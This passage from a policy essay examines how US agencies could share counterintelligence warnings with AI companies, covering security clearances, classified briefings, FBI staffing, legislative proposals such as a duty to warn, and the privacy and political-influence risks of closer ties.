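A company can't start any of these on its own. It can ask an agency to sponsor it, but the agency needs a government reason, usually a contract. A facility clearance also requires clearances for the company's most senior manager, its security officer, the head of its insider-threat programme and, generally, the chair of the board. Officials examine foreign investors too. An AI company with a large shareholder in Abu Dhabi might have to limit that shareholder's influence before it qualified.

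Recruiting former officials doesn't solve this problem either. OpenAI's job advertisement for a security investigator asks for a security clearance, but a clearance from previous government work doesn't entitle the investigator to see files about OpenAI. A board member who still advises an agency can read the files needed for that work but can't share them with the rest of the board.

One-time briefings are quicker. In February 2018, federal officials gave state election officials one-day permission to hear classified information about Russian hacking. Agencies have held similar briefings about China for technology executives. The executives leave their phones outside, and afterward they can't explain to their companies what they heard.

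Suppose an agency tells a company's security chief in a classified briefing that a consultant works for the Ministry of State Security. The security chief can't warn an engineer who is having dinner with the consultant that evening, and if the company abruptly cancels the consultant's contract, the ministry may guess why. Before the briefing ends, the security chief should ask the agency for a sentence that can be shared with colleagues. "Don't do business with this firm" is enough for most purposes, and an agency can often declassify that much without revealing its source.

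Who receives a clearance matters as much as the clearance itself. If Nvidia's chief executive had been the only person there with a clearance, officials who wanted to warn the company about him would have had nobody to tell. A company seeking clearances should seek one for an independent director, and give the FBI the names of two people to contact about the chief executive.

### How much the FBI can do

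The cuts to the FBI's counterintelligence squads had reportedly left them at 50 to 60% of their strength by October 2026. The FBI disputed this and pointed to 113 counterintelligence arrests, a 53% increase, which implies about 74 in the earlier period.

Both sets of figures could be true. Arrests often come at the end of investigations that began years before, so a squad can lose half its agents and still make more arrests for a while. The FBI may also have concentrated on cases that were nearly ready for court. An AI company needs to know how many suspicious approaches agents looked into and how many companies they warned, and neither set of figures measures that. Arrest totals also leave out preventive work, such as an agent spending three months persuading an engineer to stop seeing a fake recruiter.

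The staffing figure is probably the better guide to whether someone will call a company back, because defensive briefings and early inquiries depend on agents having time. It is weaker evidence about the most important cases, because headquarters can staff those from elsewhere. The Nvidia case also doesn't look like a staffing problem, since several of the most senior people in the government reportedly knew about it, and more agents wouldn't have changed their decision.

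Military investigators also offer help, mainly to companies with defence work. They say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives find the help one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Working without a warning

The government's silence about a contact is weak evidence that the contact is safe if the government rarely warns companies. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a consultant works for a foreign service. Silence lowers that chance to about 5% if the government would warn the company in half of all such cases, but only to about 9% if it would warn the company in one case in ten. After the Nvidia case, a cautious company should assume a warning rate closer to one in ten.

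A company can learn more from what officials do in public. When investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May 2025, Nvidia could have asked which of its own people were close to Megaspeed's management. The answer would have included Nvidia's chief executive, whom The New York Times later described standing beside Alice Huang at a bar. A company should always ask that question when it receives a records request about a customer, and the person who asks it shouldn't report to anyone who might be named in the answer.

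Many of the facts that matter aren't secret. An executive who has an affair with a manager at a major customer has a conflict of interest, whoever the manager works for. A board can require executives to disclose such relationships to a director or outside lawyer, and can keep them out of decisions about that customer. It doesn't have to know anything about Chinese intelligence to do this. An executive could still hide the relationship, but that would be a clear breach that the board could act on.

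### Proposals for closer support

The Biden and Trump administrations have both promised AI companies better information. In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum that made foreign operations against the American AI industry a high intelligence priority and required agencies to give developers timely counterintelligence information. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to work with leading developers against hackers and insider threats. The government's reported silence towards Nvidia came after both, so another general promise is unlikely to change much.

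The House Intelligence Committee heard testimony on closer government support in July 2026, and in September Trump issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and reached an accord with the industry. An executive order can change how agencies use their existing powers and money, for example by making AI companies a higher priority for the FBI or having agencies sponsor more clearances. It can't let companies intercept private messages, because only Congress can change the law against it. Companies can make useful promises in an accord, such as reporting suspicious approaches, but an accord obliges agencies to share information in return only if officials agree to that too.

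The table shows whether each of the main options would have made a difference at Nvidia. The duty in the last row would need a new law or directive.

| Proposal | What it would change | Likely effect in a case like Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances for AI company staff | Agencies would have more people they could brief | Useful only if an independent director is among them and officials decide to speak |
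| An executive order and industry accord | Agencies' priorities, and what companies voluntarily share | Small, since the president reportedly knew already and could have ordered a warning |
| The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a 2025 House bill | The NSA would write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft | None, because general advice wouldn't identify Alice Huang |
| Renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law | Companies would keep legal protection when they exchange technical details of attacks | None |
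| Renewal of Section 702 | Agencies could keep collecting foreigners' messages without a separate order for each target | More evidence for the government, but not for the company |
| A duty to warn companies about spying | Agencies would have to give a warning or record why they hadn't | Potentially large, depending on the exceptions |

More clearances would help most in ordinary cases, when an agency wants to warn a company but no one there has a clearance. They would be particularly useful to smaller AI companies without defence contracts. But they wouldn't cover the many researchers who aren't US citizens, so companies would still need unclassified warnings to share with them.

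A duty to warn about spying is the only option here that deals directly with officials who know something and stay silent. It would need exceptions for sources and open investigations, and an agency could probably have used either exception in the Nvidia case. But someone would have had to sign the decision not to warn and review it after, say, 90 days. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees could then check whether officials were withholding warnings for good reasons or to avoid embarrassing a friend of the president.

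### Privacy and political influence

Closer support would give officials more occasions to tell employers about people's private lives. The FBI has abused such information before. In 1964 it sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself, along with recordings from hotel rooms it had bugged. Officials acting in good faith can also be wrong, as the FBI was about Brian Kelley, and an employee might lose her job over an intercepted message that nobody will show her. An agency should therefore warn the targeted person first, unless it suspects that person of helping the spies, and should tell the employer only what the employer needs to know to protect itself.

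Companies may also become dependent on officials who want something else from them. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. Two weeks later, after the two men met, the government announced that it would take a stake of about 10% in the company, and Tan kept his job. A president who can raise or drop a security allegation against an executive has a great deal of influence over the company, and secret briefings to its directors would add to that influence. At Nvidia the pressure was instead to reinstate someone the board was still investigating.

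Contracts create a similar problem. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. A company that receives threat information only through clearances tied to defence work may lose access to it because of an unrelated dispute with the government. Clearances sponsored by a civilian agency and not tied to a contract would make this less likely.

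AI companies already depend on the government for export licences, contracts and visas, and foreign intelligence services also threaten their independence. These are reasons for closer ties, but they don't justify every kind of cooperation. A company can accept warnings without giving the FBI its customers' conversations, letting officials choose its managers, or monitoring staff on an agency's behalf. It should put those limits in writing before it needs help, and have someone other than the chief executive record every government request.
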